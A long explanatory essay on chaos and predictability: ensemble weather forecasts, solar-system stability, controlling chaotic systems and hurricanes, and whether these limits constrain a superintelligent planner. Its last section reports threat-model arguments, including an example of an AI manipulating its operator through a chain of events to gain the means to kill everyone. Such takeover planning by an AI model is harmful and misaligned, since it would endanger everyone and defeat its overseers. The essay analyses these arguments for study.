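The hemispheres here exclude the tropics. The lead time for an eight-day average is counted to the middle of the eight days. Each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon.

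Averaging helps because it cancels fast, unpredictable variation and leaves slow variation. Suppose a predictable slow signal accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in daily temperature. If a month contains ten independent spells of weather, averaging over it cuts the variance of the unpredictable part to a tenth, and the signal then accounts for 53 per cent of the variance in the monthly mean.

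Systematic errors do not cancel in this way. Buizza and Leutbecher corrected each forecast using the average error of 500 forecasts for past years. Without that correction, the horizon for tropical temperature was 12.5 days instead of 22, and for eight-day averages it was 6.5 days instead of more than 28.

These horizons are consistent with the two-week limit for single forecasts because they use a much looser tolerance, which counts any statistically detectable advantage, however small. A larger sample can reveal a smaller advantage. The horizon for the 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere was 18.5 days with 28 forecasts and about 22 days with all 107.

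For the same height, the single forecast lasted 17 days in the north and 21.5 in the south, while the ensemble lasted 22 and 19. The single forecast's longer range in the south does not show that it was better, because it was compared with a past state picked at random, while the ensemble was compared with the whole distribution of past states, which is harder to beat.

The theoretical limit for predicting probabilities may be much later. Buizza and Leutbecher cite a study by Richard Kleeman, who ran ensembles of thousands of members with a coarse model. In the middle latitudes, the forecast distribution took about 45 days to match the long-run one, even though the model used prescribed sea temperatures and so gained nothing from predicting the ocean.

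### Slow sources of predictability

Beyond two weeks, much of the remaining forecast skill comes from parts of the climate system that change more slowly than the weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) lists sea-surface temperature, soil moisture, snow cover and the quasi-biennial oscillation, a slow reversal of the winds in the stratosphere above the equator. A forecaster who can predict one of these can replace the ordinary seasonal average with the average for similar conditions. If a warm tropical Pacific raises a region's expected winter temperature by half a standard deviation, for example, the chance that the winter will be among the warmest third rises from 33 to 53 per cent.

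Such effects are hard to measure, as Lorenz pointed out, because the average difference in weather between winters with a warm Pacific and winters without one is much smaller than the variation within each group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation, a researcher would need about 60 winters of each kind. Few places have long enough records, so forecasters also rely on simulations.

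ECMWF has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and operational monthly forecasts since 2004. Its first seasonal system predicted the 1997–98 El Niño six months ahead. By 2013, according to Buizza and Leutbecher, its monthly ensemble could skilfully predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation about 27 days ahead, a gain of roughly one day a year since 2004. Skill for the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European weather, had risen from about 9 days to 13 in a decade.

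AI models also forecast at these ranges. Garg and colleagues report that FuXi-S2S, an AI model from 2024, extended forecast skill to 42 days. They attribute such skill to the slowly changing parts of the climate system, not to longer forecasts of individual weather systems.

### The planets after 100 million years

The solar system has a much longer horizon than the weather, but a forecaster still has to make the same choice about which question to ask. In *Is the Solar System stable?*, Laskar (2012) calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. At that rate, knowing the position to 15 millimetres instead of 15 metres would extend the horizon by only 30 million years.

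Hippke (2026), in *Mean-element Parareal*, notes that two simulations of the solar system that differ only in rounding become unrelated within about 100 million years. He therefore does not expect a faster method to reproduce the same planetary positions over billions of years. Instead, he checks that it conserves energy and angular momentum, gives the right rates of slow orbital change, and preserves the distribution of outcomes for Mercury.

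To find that distribution, Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years. All the starting states were compatible with what astronomers know, so Laskar and Gastineau treated the outcomes as equally likely. In about 1 per cent of the runs, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough for it to collide with Venus or the Sun. In one of those runs, Mars's orbit then also became elongated, and the inner planets became so unstable that the Earth could collide with Mars or Venus.

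The 1 per cent figure covers dangerously elongated orbits, not all of which led to a collision within the five billion years. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) reports 16 collisions in those runs, or 0.6 per cent. Fifteen involved Mercury, and the other was between Mars and the Sun. The paper's own 10,560 runs, which used simplified equations for the slow changes in the orbits, produced 42 collisions, or 0.4 per cent.

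The probability also depends on the period considered. An orbit's eccentricity measures how elongated it is, from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a very long ellipse. *Chaotic diffusion in the Solar System* (2008) reports that Mercury's eccentricity never exceeded 0.5 in runs over one billion years, exceeded it in 0.1 per cent of runs over two billion years, and reached 0.9 in 0.9 per cent of runs over five billion years. Nobody can predict where Mercury will be on its orbit in a billion years, but the orbit itself will very probably be much like today's.

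### Why orbits outlast the Lyapunov time

The inner planets have a Lyapunov time of about five million years, yet *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) cites estimates that Mercury's orbit has a half-life of 30 to 40 billion years. The two figures differ because the fast-growing errors in planetary systems affect mainly angles, such as the direction in which an orbit's long axis points. The shape and tilt of the orbit drift much more slowly.

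Mogavero and colleagues calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of a model of the inner planets to find what limits this drift. The exponents correspond to times ranging from a few million to about 500 million years. The strongest interactions that cause the chaos leave three combinations of the orbits' shapes and tilts unchanged, and only weaker interactions alter them. As long as these combinations stay nearly constant, they limit how elongated or tilted the orbits can become.

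To test this explanation, Mogavero and colleagues removed some of the weak influences, mainly those of Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. The largest Lyapunov exponents hardly changed, but the three combinations drifted much more slowly. The time for 1 per cent of runs to become unstable rose from 5 billion years to about 20 billion in their more detailed model, and from about 15 billion to more than 100 billion in a simpler one. A short Lyapunov time therefore does not imply that a system will soon break up.

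### When the statistics fail too

In the same system of planets, a small model error can badly distort long-run probabilities. General relativity makes the long axis of Mercury's orbit turn at 5.58 arcseconds a year instead of 5.15. The faster rate is farther from that of Jupiter's orbit, 4.25, which weakens a resonance that can stretch Mercury's orbit. When Laskar left relativity out of 1,000 simulations, Mercury's eccentricity reached 0.9 in more than half of them, compared with about 1 per cent of simulations when he included it.

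Influences from outside a system can matter as much as the equations used to model it. Most simulations treat the solar system as isolated, but Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, added realistic encounters with other stars. Five of their 1,000 runs lost at least one planet, compared with one of 1,000 when they made the stars a thousand times lighter. Those counts are too small to be conclusive, but four of the five runs that lost planets included an unusually strong encounter. From several thousand runs in all, they estimate that passing stars raise the odds of Mercury becoming unstable by 50 to 80 per cent. Pluto, which earlier studies had found completely stable, escaped or collided in 39 of the 1,000 runs.

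Conditions can also change permanently, so that past statistics no longer apply. A 4 per cent fall in one constant produced the fish pond's three-week cycle, but a forecaster relying on old records would have expected irregular changes to continue. *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) describes a possible case among the outer planets. Astronomers had expected these planets to remain stable long after the Sun's death, but if the ageing Sun sheds its mass in uneven bursts, they could become unstable while it is still losing mass.

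Some systems have more than one set of long-run statistics under the same conditions, because they have several attractors. Lorenz called a system with a single set transitive, and one with two or more intransitive. His three equations are intransitive when r is between about 24.06 and 24.74, since some starting states lead to steady convection and others to permanent chaos. Averaging over all starting states can be misleading in an intransitive system. If half of them lead to a climate of 5 °C and half to one of 15 °C, the average of 10 °C matches neither climate.

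Lorenz called a system "almost intransitive" if it spends long periods in one regime and then switches to another. He suggested that ice ages and the warm periods between them might be an example, but did not know whether the real climate behaves this way. A record from one regime can look steady even though a switch is possible. If a switch has a 1 per cent chance of happening each century, about 98 of every 100 records lasting 150 years will not contain one.

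Simulations can miss rare events too. If an outcome occurs in none of n independent runs, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. In *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015), the Earth's orbit stayed stable in all 1,600 runs, so the probability of instability could still be as high as about 0.19 per cent. Laskar and Gastineau found the Earth in danger in one run out of 2,501, or about 0.04 per cent, which is consistent with that limit.

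### A test for what remains predictable

With a good model, a forecaster can tell most of these cases apart by comparing ensembles. The forecaster should compare the quantity of interest, such as average winter temperature or Mercury's greatest eccentricity, because another quantity may give a different answer. A standard method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Kaib and Raymond used this test to show that strong stellar encounters change the distribution of Mercury's greatest eccentricity.

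| Ensembles to compare | Result | What the forecaster can use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from the present state, and the long-run statistics | They still differ | Probabilities based on the present state |
| | They agree | Long-run statistics only |
| Runs from very different starting states, under the same conditions | They come to agree quickly | One set of statistics for all starting states |
| | They agree only after a long time | Statistics for the present regime, for a limited period |
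| | They never agree | Separate statistics for each attractor |
| Runs with slightly different conditions or equations | They differ by more than the tolerance | Statistics only for conditions the forecaster can also predict |

The inner solar system has no long-run statistics to use in the first comparison. Mogavero and colleagues found that its distribution of orbits keeps spreading and never reaches equilibrium, so any probability given for Mercury depends on the date as well as the starting state. The system is also sensitive to the kind of change made in the third comparison, as the effect of leaving out relativity shows.

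Slow swings in a climate model could come from the ocean or from almost intransitive behaviour in the atmosphere. Lorenz warned that researchers could mistake one for the other. They can tell the two apart by holding the model's sea temperatures fixed. If the swings stop, they depended on changes in the ocean. If they continue, the atmosphere or another part of the model must be producing them.

Simulations are finite, so a researcher cannot always tell whether ensembles will never agree or just need more time. The test also cannot detect an influence that every version of the model leaves out, such as passing stars, which most earlier simulations omitted. A forecaster with no model can only compare different parts of the historical record. Disagreement between them probably means that the statistics have changed, but they may agree only because the record is too short to include a switch.

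## Can a system be controlled beyond the point where it can be predicted?

A controller can often hold a system near a chosen state for far longer than anyone could predict it, by measuring and correcting it continually. Each correction relies on a forecast that only has to last until the next one, so the predictability horizon limits the time between corrections rather than the total time the system can be controlled. For example, someone balancing a broom on one hand can keep it upright for minutes, even though they can't predict which way it would fall if the hand stopped moving.

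Suppose an error doubles every hour, the tolerance is 10 units, and the controller can measure and correct the error to within 1 unit. Without further corrections, the horizon is 3.3 hours. With a correction every hour, the error never exceeds 2 units. Critics of Heninger's pinball calculation similarly point out that a real player can use the flippers to correct the ball's path.

### Holding a chaotic system near one orbit

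The corrections needed to control a chaotic system can be very small. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) started from the fact that a chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, all of them unstable. A system exactly on one of these orbits would repeat itself forever, but any deviation grows. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to a chosen orbit, then make a small change to one of the system's parameters at each step to keep it there.

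The fish pond from earlier sections shows how this works. Its rule is x′ = rx(1 − x), and the population varies chaotically when r is 3.9. One population would stay the same from week to week:

x* = 1 − 1/r = 0.744

The slope of the rule at this point is 2 − r, or −1.9, so a small deviation changes sign and grows 1.9-fold each week. Changing r by Δr shifts the next population by x*(1 − x*)Δr, or 0.19Δr. If the deviation is now d, next week's deviation is therefore

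d′ ≈ −1.9d + 0.19Δr

Setting d′ to zero gives Δr ≈ 10d, so a manager who can change r by up to 0.1 can correct any deviation of up to 0.01. Because the formula ignores terms in d², the first correction reduces a deviation of 0.01 to about 0.0009 rather than zero. A second reduces it to less than 0.00001. After that, the manager hardly needs to change r.

The population must first come within 0.01 of 0.744 on its own. This takes roughly 70 weeks on average, judging by how often the population enters a similar range when r is 4. Halving the permitted change in r about doubles the wait.

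The method still works if random shocks are small enough. With accurate measurements and shocks of up to 0.005 a week, the manager can keep the population within 0.01 of 0.744 for years, whereas a forecaster would lose track of the uncontrolled population within about ten weeks. Ott and colleagues found that occasional larger shocks push the system away from the orbit, and it then moves chaotically until it happens to return.

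They also argued that chaos can be useful to an engineer, because small changes to a chaotic system can select any of many different orbits, whereas small changes to a system with a stable cycle can only alter that cycle slightly. The method does not need the system's equations. Delay embedding can use measurements to estimate the orbit, how fast deviations from it grow, and how it responds to the parameter. Physicists soon used the method to switch a real chaotic system between two orbits at will.

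### How much information does control require?

A controller needs information about the system at least as fast as the instability destroys it. The data-rate theorem, which control theorists established around the early 2000s, gives the exact minimum for a linear system. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the factors by which deviations grow per step in the unstable directions, the controller must receive R bits per step, where

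R > log₂|a₁| + log₂|a₂| + …

Directions in which deviations shrink do not add to the required data rate. The case of one unstable direction, in which deviations grow by a factor of |a| per step, shows why there is a minimum rate. If the state lies in an interval of width W, that interval stretches to width |a|W by the next step. A message of R bits can identify which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains the state. The remaining width is |a|W/2^R, which is smaller than W only if R exceeds log₂|a|.

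Near the pond's steady population, the manager needs at least log₂ 1.9, or 0.93, bits of information a week. Without shocks, one yes-or-no measurement a week is therefore enough in principle. The manager checks whether the population is in the upper or lower half of its possible range, and the uncertainty shrinks by 5 per cent each week.

Just tracking a chaotic system also requires a minimum rate of information, as in the earlier example of messages to Mars. A controller can use the same information to stop deviations from growing. The rate needed for control depends on the orbit the controller is meant to hold, so it can differ from the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which describes the whole attractor.

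The theorem gives only a minimum data rate, and it assumes that the controller can push hard enough in every unstable direction. Controlling a system with a thousand directions in which errors double every hour would require just over 1,000 bits an hour. Any telephone line could carry that much, but the controller would also need measurements that distinguish all thousand directions.

### Reaching a distant state

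Targeting uses small pushes to send a chaotic system to a distant state. *The control of chaos*, a review of the field, treats targeting as a separate problem from holding the system on an orbit. Targeting can also shorten the wait for the system to come near an orbit.

In the number-doubling system, a push that changes only the binary digits after the twentieth is smaller than one millionth, but 20 steps later those digits are at the front. A controller can send the system almost anywhere in its range by choosing them. But the controller must know and adjust the present state to about one part in a billion to land within a thousandth of the target.

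The same trade-off applies to other chaotic systems. To move the outcome by a distance D after a time T, a single push must have a size of about

p = De^(−λT)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. An earlier push can therefore be smaller. But an initial error δ grows to δe^(λT) over the same period, and this must not exceed the tolerance Δ. Combining the two conditions gives

p ≥ δD/Δ

To move the outcome by more than the tolerance, a controller must use a push larger than its uncertainty about the starting state. A smaller push would have to come so early that this uncertainty would affect the outcome more than the push did. A disturbance as small as a butterfly's wingbeat may change the weather weeks later, but an agent can use this sensitivity to steer the outcome only if it can predict what its push will do.

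NASA used this kind of sensitivity with ISEE-3, a spacecraft that had been studying the solar wind from a point between the Earth and the Sun. In the early 1980s, its engineers made small thruster burns to send it past the Moon several times, until the Moon's gravity sent it towards the comet Giacobini–Zinner. It flew through the comet's tail in September 1985. The engineers could predict the effect of each burn because they knew the equations very accurately, had only one small object to steer, and could track it and correct its path.

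### Von Neumann's hope for the weather

The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that computers would make it possible to control the weather. The physicist Freeman Dyson, recalling a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950, summarized the idea in his book *Infinite in All Directions*: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Writers often credit these words to von Neumann, but Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces them to Dyson's book.

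*The Control of Dynamical Systems* describes the 1990 method as "very much in the spirit of von Neumann". Once the horizon has passed, a single push may only move a chaotic system from one unpredictable path to another, but repeated corrections can avoid this problem. The comparison with von Neumann is misleading if it suggests that control can replace prediction, because a controller also has to predict an unstable process, though only for a short time.

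Early attempts to control hurricanes did not use chaos in this way. In Project Stormfury, from 1962 to 1981, American aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to weaken them, but researchers never confirmed a reliable effect.

Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues (2005), in *Controlling the evolution of a simulated hurricane through optimal perturbations*, calculated which changes to the air would do most to alter a storm. They adapted a data assimilation method that normally finds the smallest change to a starting state that makes a forecast fit later observations, and replaced the observations with the outcome they wanted. One experiment used Hurricane Iniki, which struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1992. The method moved the simulated storm to a chosen position within six hours, and the storm then passed the island on a track parallel to the original one.

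In other experiments, the researchers set the method to minimise wind damage to property from Hurricanes Iniki and Andrew. It weakened the damaging winds around the time when the calculation counted damage, rather than steering the storms away from built-up areas as the researchers had expected. The winds soon returned. A controller that optimises for one moment can leave the storm almost as dangerous the rest of the time.

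The changes also required an enormous amount of energy. Halving the model's grid spacing cut the energy needed by more than half, since a finer grid allows more precisely shaped changes. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that weather control would become much more believable if this trend continued below 1 km. But small patterns quickly become unpredictable, so controlling them would require much faster measurements and corrections.

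### Control from imperfect observations

In Hoffman's experiments, the controller had exact information about the simulated storm. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) object in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* that earlier studies of this kind in effect assumed infinite predictability.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, removed this assumption in a much simpler system. One run of Lorenz's three equations stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy measurements, every 0.08 time units, from which it could estimate the state to within about 0.32. The controller had to keep the run circling one of the two steady states without crossing to the other.

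After each measurement, the controller ran three forecasts about 3 time units, or four loops, ahead. If any of them crossed over, it gave nature a small push at each of the next seven time steps. It based the direction of the push on the difference between a forecast that crossed over and one that did not. Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs for each push size, each lasting 80 time units, and counted a run as successful only if nature never crossed over.

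| Size of each push | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |

Pushes of 0.03 are about 2 per cent of the typical measurement error. This is consistent with the minimum for a single push, because the controller pushed repeatedly and kept checking the result. For example, seven pushes of 0.05 add up to 0.35, which is about equal to the error in the estimated state.

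Larger pushes did worse because some were made in response to false alarms. A push of 0.5 is about as large as the distance nature moves in one time step, so an unnecessary one could do harm. Random pushes were ineffective. Forecasts shorter than about 2.5 loops were also ineffective, because a crossing takes about 2.3 loops to develop. The controller could therefore keep nature in place for 80 time units with forecasts only 3 time units long, but it needed those forecasts.

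Later work has extended the approach to larger systems. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small pushes to prevent extreme values in the ring model from earlier sections, even though the controller observed only part of it. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) tested a more systematic way of choosing pushes. The method treats the desired future as if it were an observation and uses data assimilation to find a small change to the present that would lead to that future.

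Sawada and colleagues then applied this method to a simulated tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, the controller made a one-hour forecast and removed some water vapour from the lowest layer of air. This weakened the storm in five of six experiments. Removing vapour about 250 km from the storm's centre was most effective, and the area treated at any one time could be less than 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier proposal to cool the ocean surface would have required treating about 100,000 square kilometres.

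Other assumptions in the experiment also favoured the controller. The controller had accurate measurements of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km, and its forecasts used the same model as the simulated storm. Removing the vapour would mean cutting evaporation from the sea by roughly 25 to 50 per cent in the treated areas, which nobody knows how to do in a storm.

### Nudging Hurricane Sandy

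A Japanese research programme aims to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026). Another recent proposal is to redirect extreme weather when it is still days away. Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, report that controlling Lorenz's three-equation system took less than 0.03 per cent of its energy, and that controlling a simple model of the jet stream usually took less than 2 per cent.

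*Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (Huang, 2026) tested the idea on Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey in 2012, using Aurora, one of the AI models from the section on AI forecasts. Huang calculated where neighbouring parcels of air would separate fastest, chose three such places around the Caribbean, and changed the air there as intense cloud seeding might. Aurora then produced a seven-day forecast of the storm.

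| Change to the air | Shift in Sandy's position after seven days |
|---|---|
| Strong seeding within 300 km of three sensitive sites | 361 km |
| The same, at random sites (average of five trials) | 98 km |
| Strong seeding within 100 km of the sensitive sites | 18 km |
| Near-realistic seeding within 300 km of the sensitive sites | 9 km |

Choosing the right places helped, but the changes were still large in practical terms. The strong seeding warmed the air by 13 to 21 °C across areas 600 km wide. Silver iodide forms ice only in cloud well below freezing, but the air at those heights over the Caribbean is normally above freezing. Huang acknowledges that the changes exceed what cloud seeding can do, and presents the results as a sensitivity test.

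The method for choosing sites also worked less well over the Pacific, where a disturbance can travel along the jet stream to the Atlantic. Pushes at sites chosen this way moved Sandy by 100 km, while a push at a single site moved it by an average of 168 km across 25 sites on a regular grid. Pushes at three sites along one line of longitude, which Huang identified from the grid results, moved it by 508 km. A controller could find such sites by running a model many times before acting, but only if the model correctly predicted the effect of each push a week ahead.

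Aurora may not be reliable enough for this. It does not enforce conservation of energy, and it was one of the six AI models that Selz and Craig tested in 2026, none of which reproduced the butterfly effect realistically. Aurora may therefore leave out small disturbances that would make a real storm's response less predictable. A stronger test would follow Miyoshi and Sun by running the storm in a detailed physics-based model and giving the controller only realistic observations of it.

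The atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel described the trade-off in Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*. A weaker push needs more time to grow, so it must come earlier, when its outcome is harder to predict.

### What stops control

A controller fails if it is too weak to overcome the growth of a deviation. If deviations grow by a factor a per step and the controller can reduce them by at most U per step, it can recover only from deviations smaller than U/(a − 1). Such weakness is the main obstacle to controlling hurricanes. One tool Hoffman and colleagues considered was a satellite that would beam 6 gigawatts of solar power into the air as microwaves. At the intensity they assumed, it would heat an area just 2 km across.

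Delay weakens the same controller. If the fish-pond manager needs an extra week to act on each measurement, the deviation grows 1.9-fold, so a change of 0.1 in r can correct an original deviation of only 0.005. With five extra weeks, the limit is 0.0004. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) showed in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* how to calculate a correction one or more cycles before it is due. This gives a slow controller time to act, but each correction then relies on a longer forecast, and any measurement error has more time to grow.

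The controller must also measure variables from which it can infer the rest. Lorenz's equations stay the same if X and Y both change sign, so measurements of Z alone cannot show which steady state the system is circling. Measurements of X alone were enough for Miyoshi and Sun's controller, which succeeded in all 40 runs with pushes of 0.05.

Systems with many unstable directions are much harder to control. The method of Ott and colleagues works only once the system comes close to the chosen orbit, and the wait for this grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as does the wait for a weather analogue. If the pond had ten independent populations that all had to come equally close at the same time, the wait would be about 70¹⁰ weeks, or some 50 million billion years. Targeting can shorten the wait, but it requires finding the right pushes. *Regime identification and control of extremes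 in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) states that choosing their best time, place and strength is computationally impractical in a full model of the atmosphere. Hoffman and colleagues managed a simpler version by fixing the time in advance and looking only six hours ahead.

Even successful control can do harm outside the part of the system the controller is watching. Emanuel pointed out that the altered track in the Sandy simulation came dangerously close to Nantucket, an island off Massachusetts. Hoffman and colleagues give the example that steering a hurricane away from New Orleans might leave farmers in the Midwest without rain they need. Within a few weeks, the intervention would also have altered individual storms around the world, and nobody could calculate which places had gained or lost.

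## What do these limits mean for a superintelligent planner?

Even a superintelligence could not predict a chaotic system indefinitely, because it would have to obey the same laws of physics as any other forecaster. Researchers disagree about how much this would affect its ability to make and carry out plans. Some argue that chaos would leave it with little advantage over people in important areas. Critics reply that a planner seldom needs the predictions that chaos prevents.

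### The argument for a ceiling

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the assumption that almost every task leaves ample room for improvement on human ability. Some tasks leave none because they are too easy. Most people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, so a superintelligence could not play it better. Other tasks may be so hard that nobody can do them well, however intelligent. Heninger and Johnson say that these tasks have a low ceiling, and they use chaos to argue that such tasks exist:

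1. Doing a task well often requires predicting what each possible action will lead to.
2. In a chaotic system, no amount of intelligence makes reliable predictions possible beyond some horizon, because some initial error always remains.
3. Tasks that depend on such predictions therefore have a ceiling that more intelligence cannot raise.
4. Some tasks that people care about, such as predicting an individual's behaviour, are probably of this kind.

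They conclude that even unlimited cognitive ability would not give unlimited skill. They accept that many other tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability, and that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed.

This conclusion is sound, but it does not show that people are close to the limit of what can be predicted. In Heninger's pinball calculation, knowing the ball's position to within the size of an atom, rather than 0.1 mm, triples the number of bounces a player can predict.

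Critics also point out that being unable to predict a pinball's path far ahead does not limit how high a player can score. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper, then repeatedly send it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers. This keeps it away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. The best players can keep a ball in play almost until they tire, even though nobody could predict their hundredth shot at the start of the game. A player who cared only about the score could also tamper with the machine. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that an AI could outplay people by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board.

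The pinball reply works only if the planner can choose which parts of a system to rely on. Someone who has to name the date of a storm two months ahead has no predictable part to rely on.

A further objection is that if chaos ruled out effective planning, it would rule out human success too. People cannot predict the weather a month ahead, but they still grow food and build cities. Anyone arguing that a superintelligence would gain little must also show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and continuing scientific progress is evidence against that. The objection refutes the claim that chaos alone would prevent a superintelligence from outdoing humanity, but not Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that some ceilings exist.

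### Does intelligence help less over longer periods?

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, reach a stronger conclusion. They imagine two competing firms. An AI runs one of them, while the other has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The further ahead a forecaster looks, the more uncertain the outcome, until the best forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb.
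2. Leading a company or a country depends on distant outcomes that involve many people, so much of it lies beyond that point.
3. Superior intelligence is therefore less of an advantage in long-term strategy than in short-term work such as engineering.
4. People can use AI systems that have only short-term goals to do the short-term work.

They conclude that an AI with long-term goals would probably not have a decisive advantage over people who have such help.

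As evidence, they cite the cognitive scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
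| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

If leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to be in the top 0.1 per cent for that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean.

The scores are weak evidence for this, because employers also select leaders for other traits. Suppose boards appoint the top 1 per cent of candidates by their total score on ten independent, equally important traits, one of which is cognitive ability. The average appointee would then be only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, almost exactly the figure for heads of large Swedish firms, even though every extra point of cognitive ability is as useful as the last. A candidate ten standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability and average in everything else would have a total score of 10, compared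 with 8.4 for the average appointee. The scores also rise with the size of the firm, although larger firms involve more people and so should be harder to predict.

AI Impacts similarly objects that finding the best rules of thumb for a chaotic system can itself be very difficult. The skill needed for the best possible performance therefore doesn't necessarily fall as the horizon lengthens, although each further gain in intelligence brings less benefit. AI Impacts also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

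### Growth and rivalry

Another objection is that wealth and technology, unlike the weather, do not stay within a fixed range. They have kept growing for centuries, and an early lead can persist or widen, as with the savings accounts in the first section. A planner who raised an economy's growth rate from 2 to 3 per cent a year would make it almost twice as large after 70 years as it would otherwise have been, without predicting the events of any particular year.

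Intelligence may add little to the forecast of a growth trend, since anyone can extend the trend, but it can still help with the much harder task of finding the inventions that would raise it. Physical limits must end the growth eventually, but until then chaos does not prevent a better planner from building up a lead.

A superintelligence competing with people would also only have to outperform them, and could still fall far short of the best possible performance. Small advantages add up over many rounds. An agent with a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 1,001 independent rounds has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of them.

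The size of a superintelligent planner's advantage depends on its opponents. Barak and Edelman are right that the relevant opponents are people with their own AI tools, who may be much harder to beat than people without them. Chaos limits both sides, so we can't tell from those limits which would win.

### When adjusting matters more than forecasting

A planner who can change course may have little use for long-range forecasts. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, a paper that an economics journal published in 2021, modelled a decision-maker who tries to keep a choice X close to an ideal value that changes over time. X could be a firm's output or the rate of a tax. The cost in each period is

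½(new X − ideal value)² + ½α(new X − old X)²

where α sets the cost of changing course. Because this cost depends on the square of the change, one large late adjustment costs more than several small early ones, which should make early warnings valuable. The best choice is

new X = a(old X) + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …

where μₜ is the value that the decision-maker expects to be ideal t periods from now. The weights b shrink by a constant factor with each period.

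Millner and Heyen regard α = 3 as a fairly high adjustment cost. If the decision-maker also discounts results by 5 per cent per period, the old choice gets a weight of 0.58, and the values expected for the current period and the next two get 0.19, 0.11 and 0.06. The value expected ten periods ahead gets about 0.0005, so even a large error in that forecast would hardly change the decision.

They then asked how the decision-maker would divide a fixed budget of forecast accuracy between near and distant periods. Most of it went to forecasts one to four periods ahead, and very little went to those more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment costs were very high. This is because every distant period eventually becomes a near one, and accurate short-range forecasts can then correct the earlier long-range ones.

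Long-range forecasts matter more for decisions that the planner cannot revise. AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who have to choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it if the weather turns out badly.

The model also assumes that the planner does not influence the environment. Millner and Heyen therefore consider it less suitable for large entities whose actions affect what they are trying to predict. A powerful superintelligence would be such an entity. It might need forecasts even less than the model implies if it could make its surroundings more predictable, but it might need them more if its actions provoked unpredictable reactions. The model leaves out irreversible mistakes too, and these can make early warning essential.

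### Which plans does chaos constrain?

Chaos rules out some kinds of plan and barely affects others, depending on what the planner has to predict:

| Type of plan | What the planner must predict | How chaos constrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain of exact predictions | The particular outcome of every step, in advance | Rules it out if the chain depends on a chaotic system beyond its horizon |
| Repeated correction | What will happen before the next correction | Limits the time between corrections |
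| Robust accumulation of resources | Averages, trends and which resources will be useful | Little, unless the statistics change |
| Short decisive action | Events until the action is complete | Little, if the action ends within the horizon |

AI Impacts describes an extreme example of a plan that relies on a long chain of events. An AI says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in a later conversation, and this sets off events that eventually give the AI the means to kill everyone. No intelligence could design such a plan in advance, because at some point the chain would depend on something chaotic. AI Impacts adds that few people's concerns about AI rest on plans like this.

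Long chains of steps are fragile even without chaos. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of going as planned, a chain of 1,000 independent steps will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. But if failures are reversible, a planner who can notice a failed step and repeat it will need only about 1,010 attempts at individual steps, on average, to finish all 1,000. The planner must keep observing and intervening, as with feedback control of a physical system, so cutting off its access would stop the plan.

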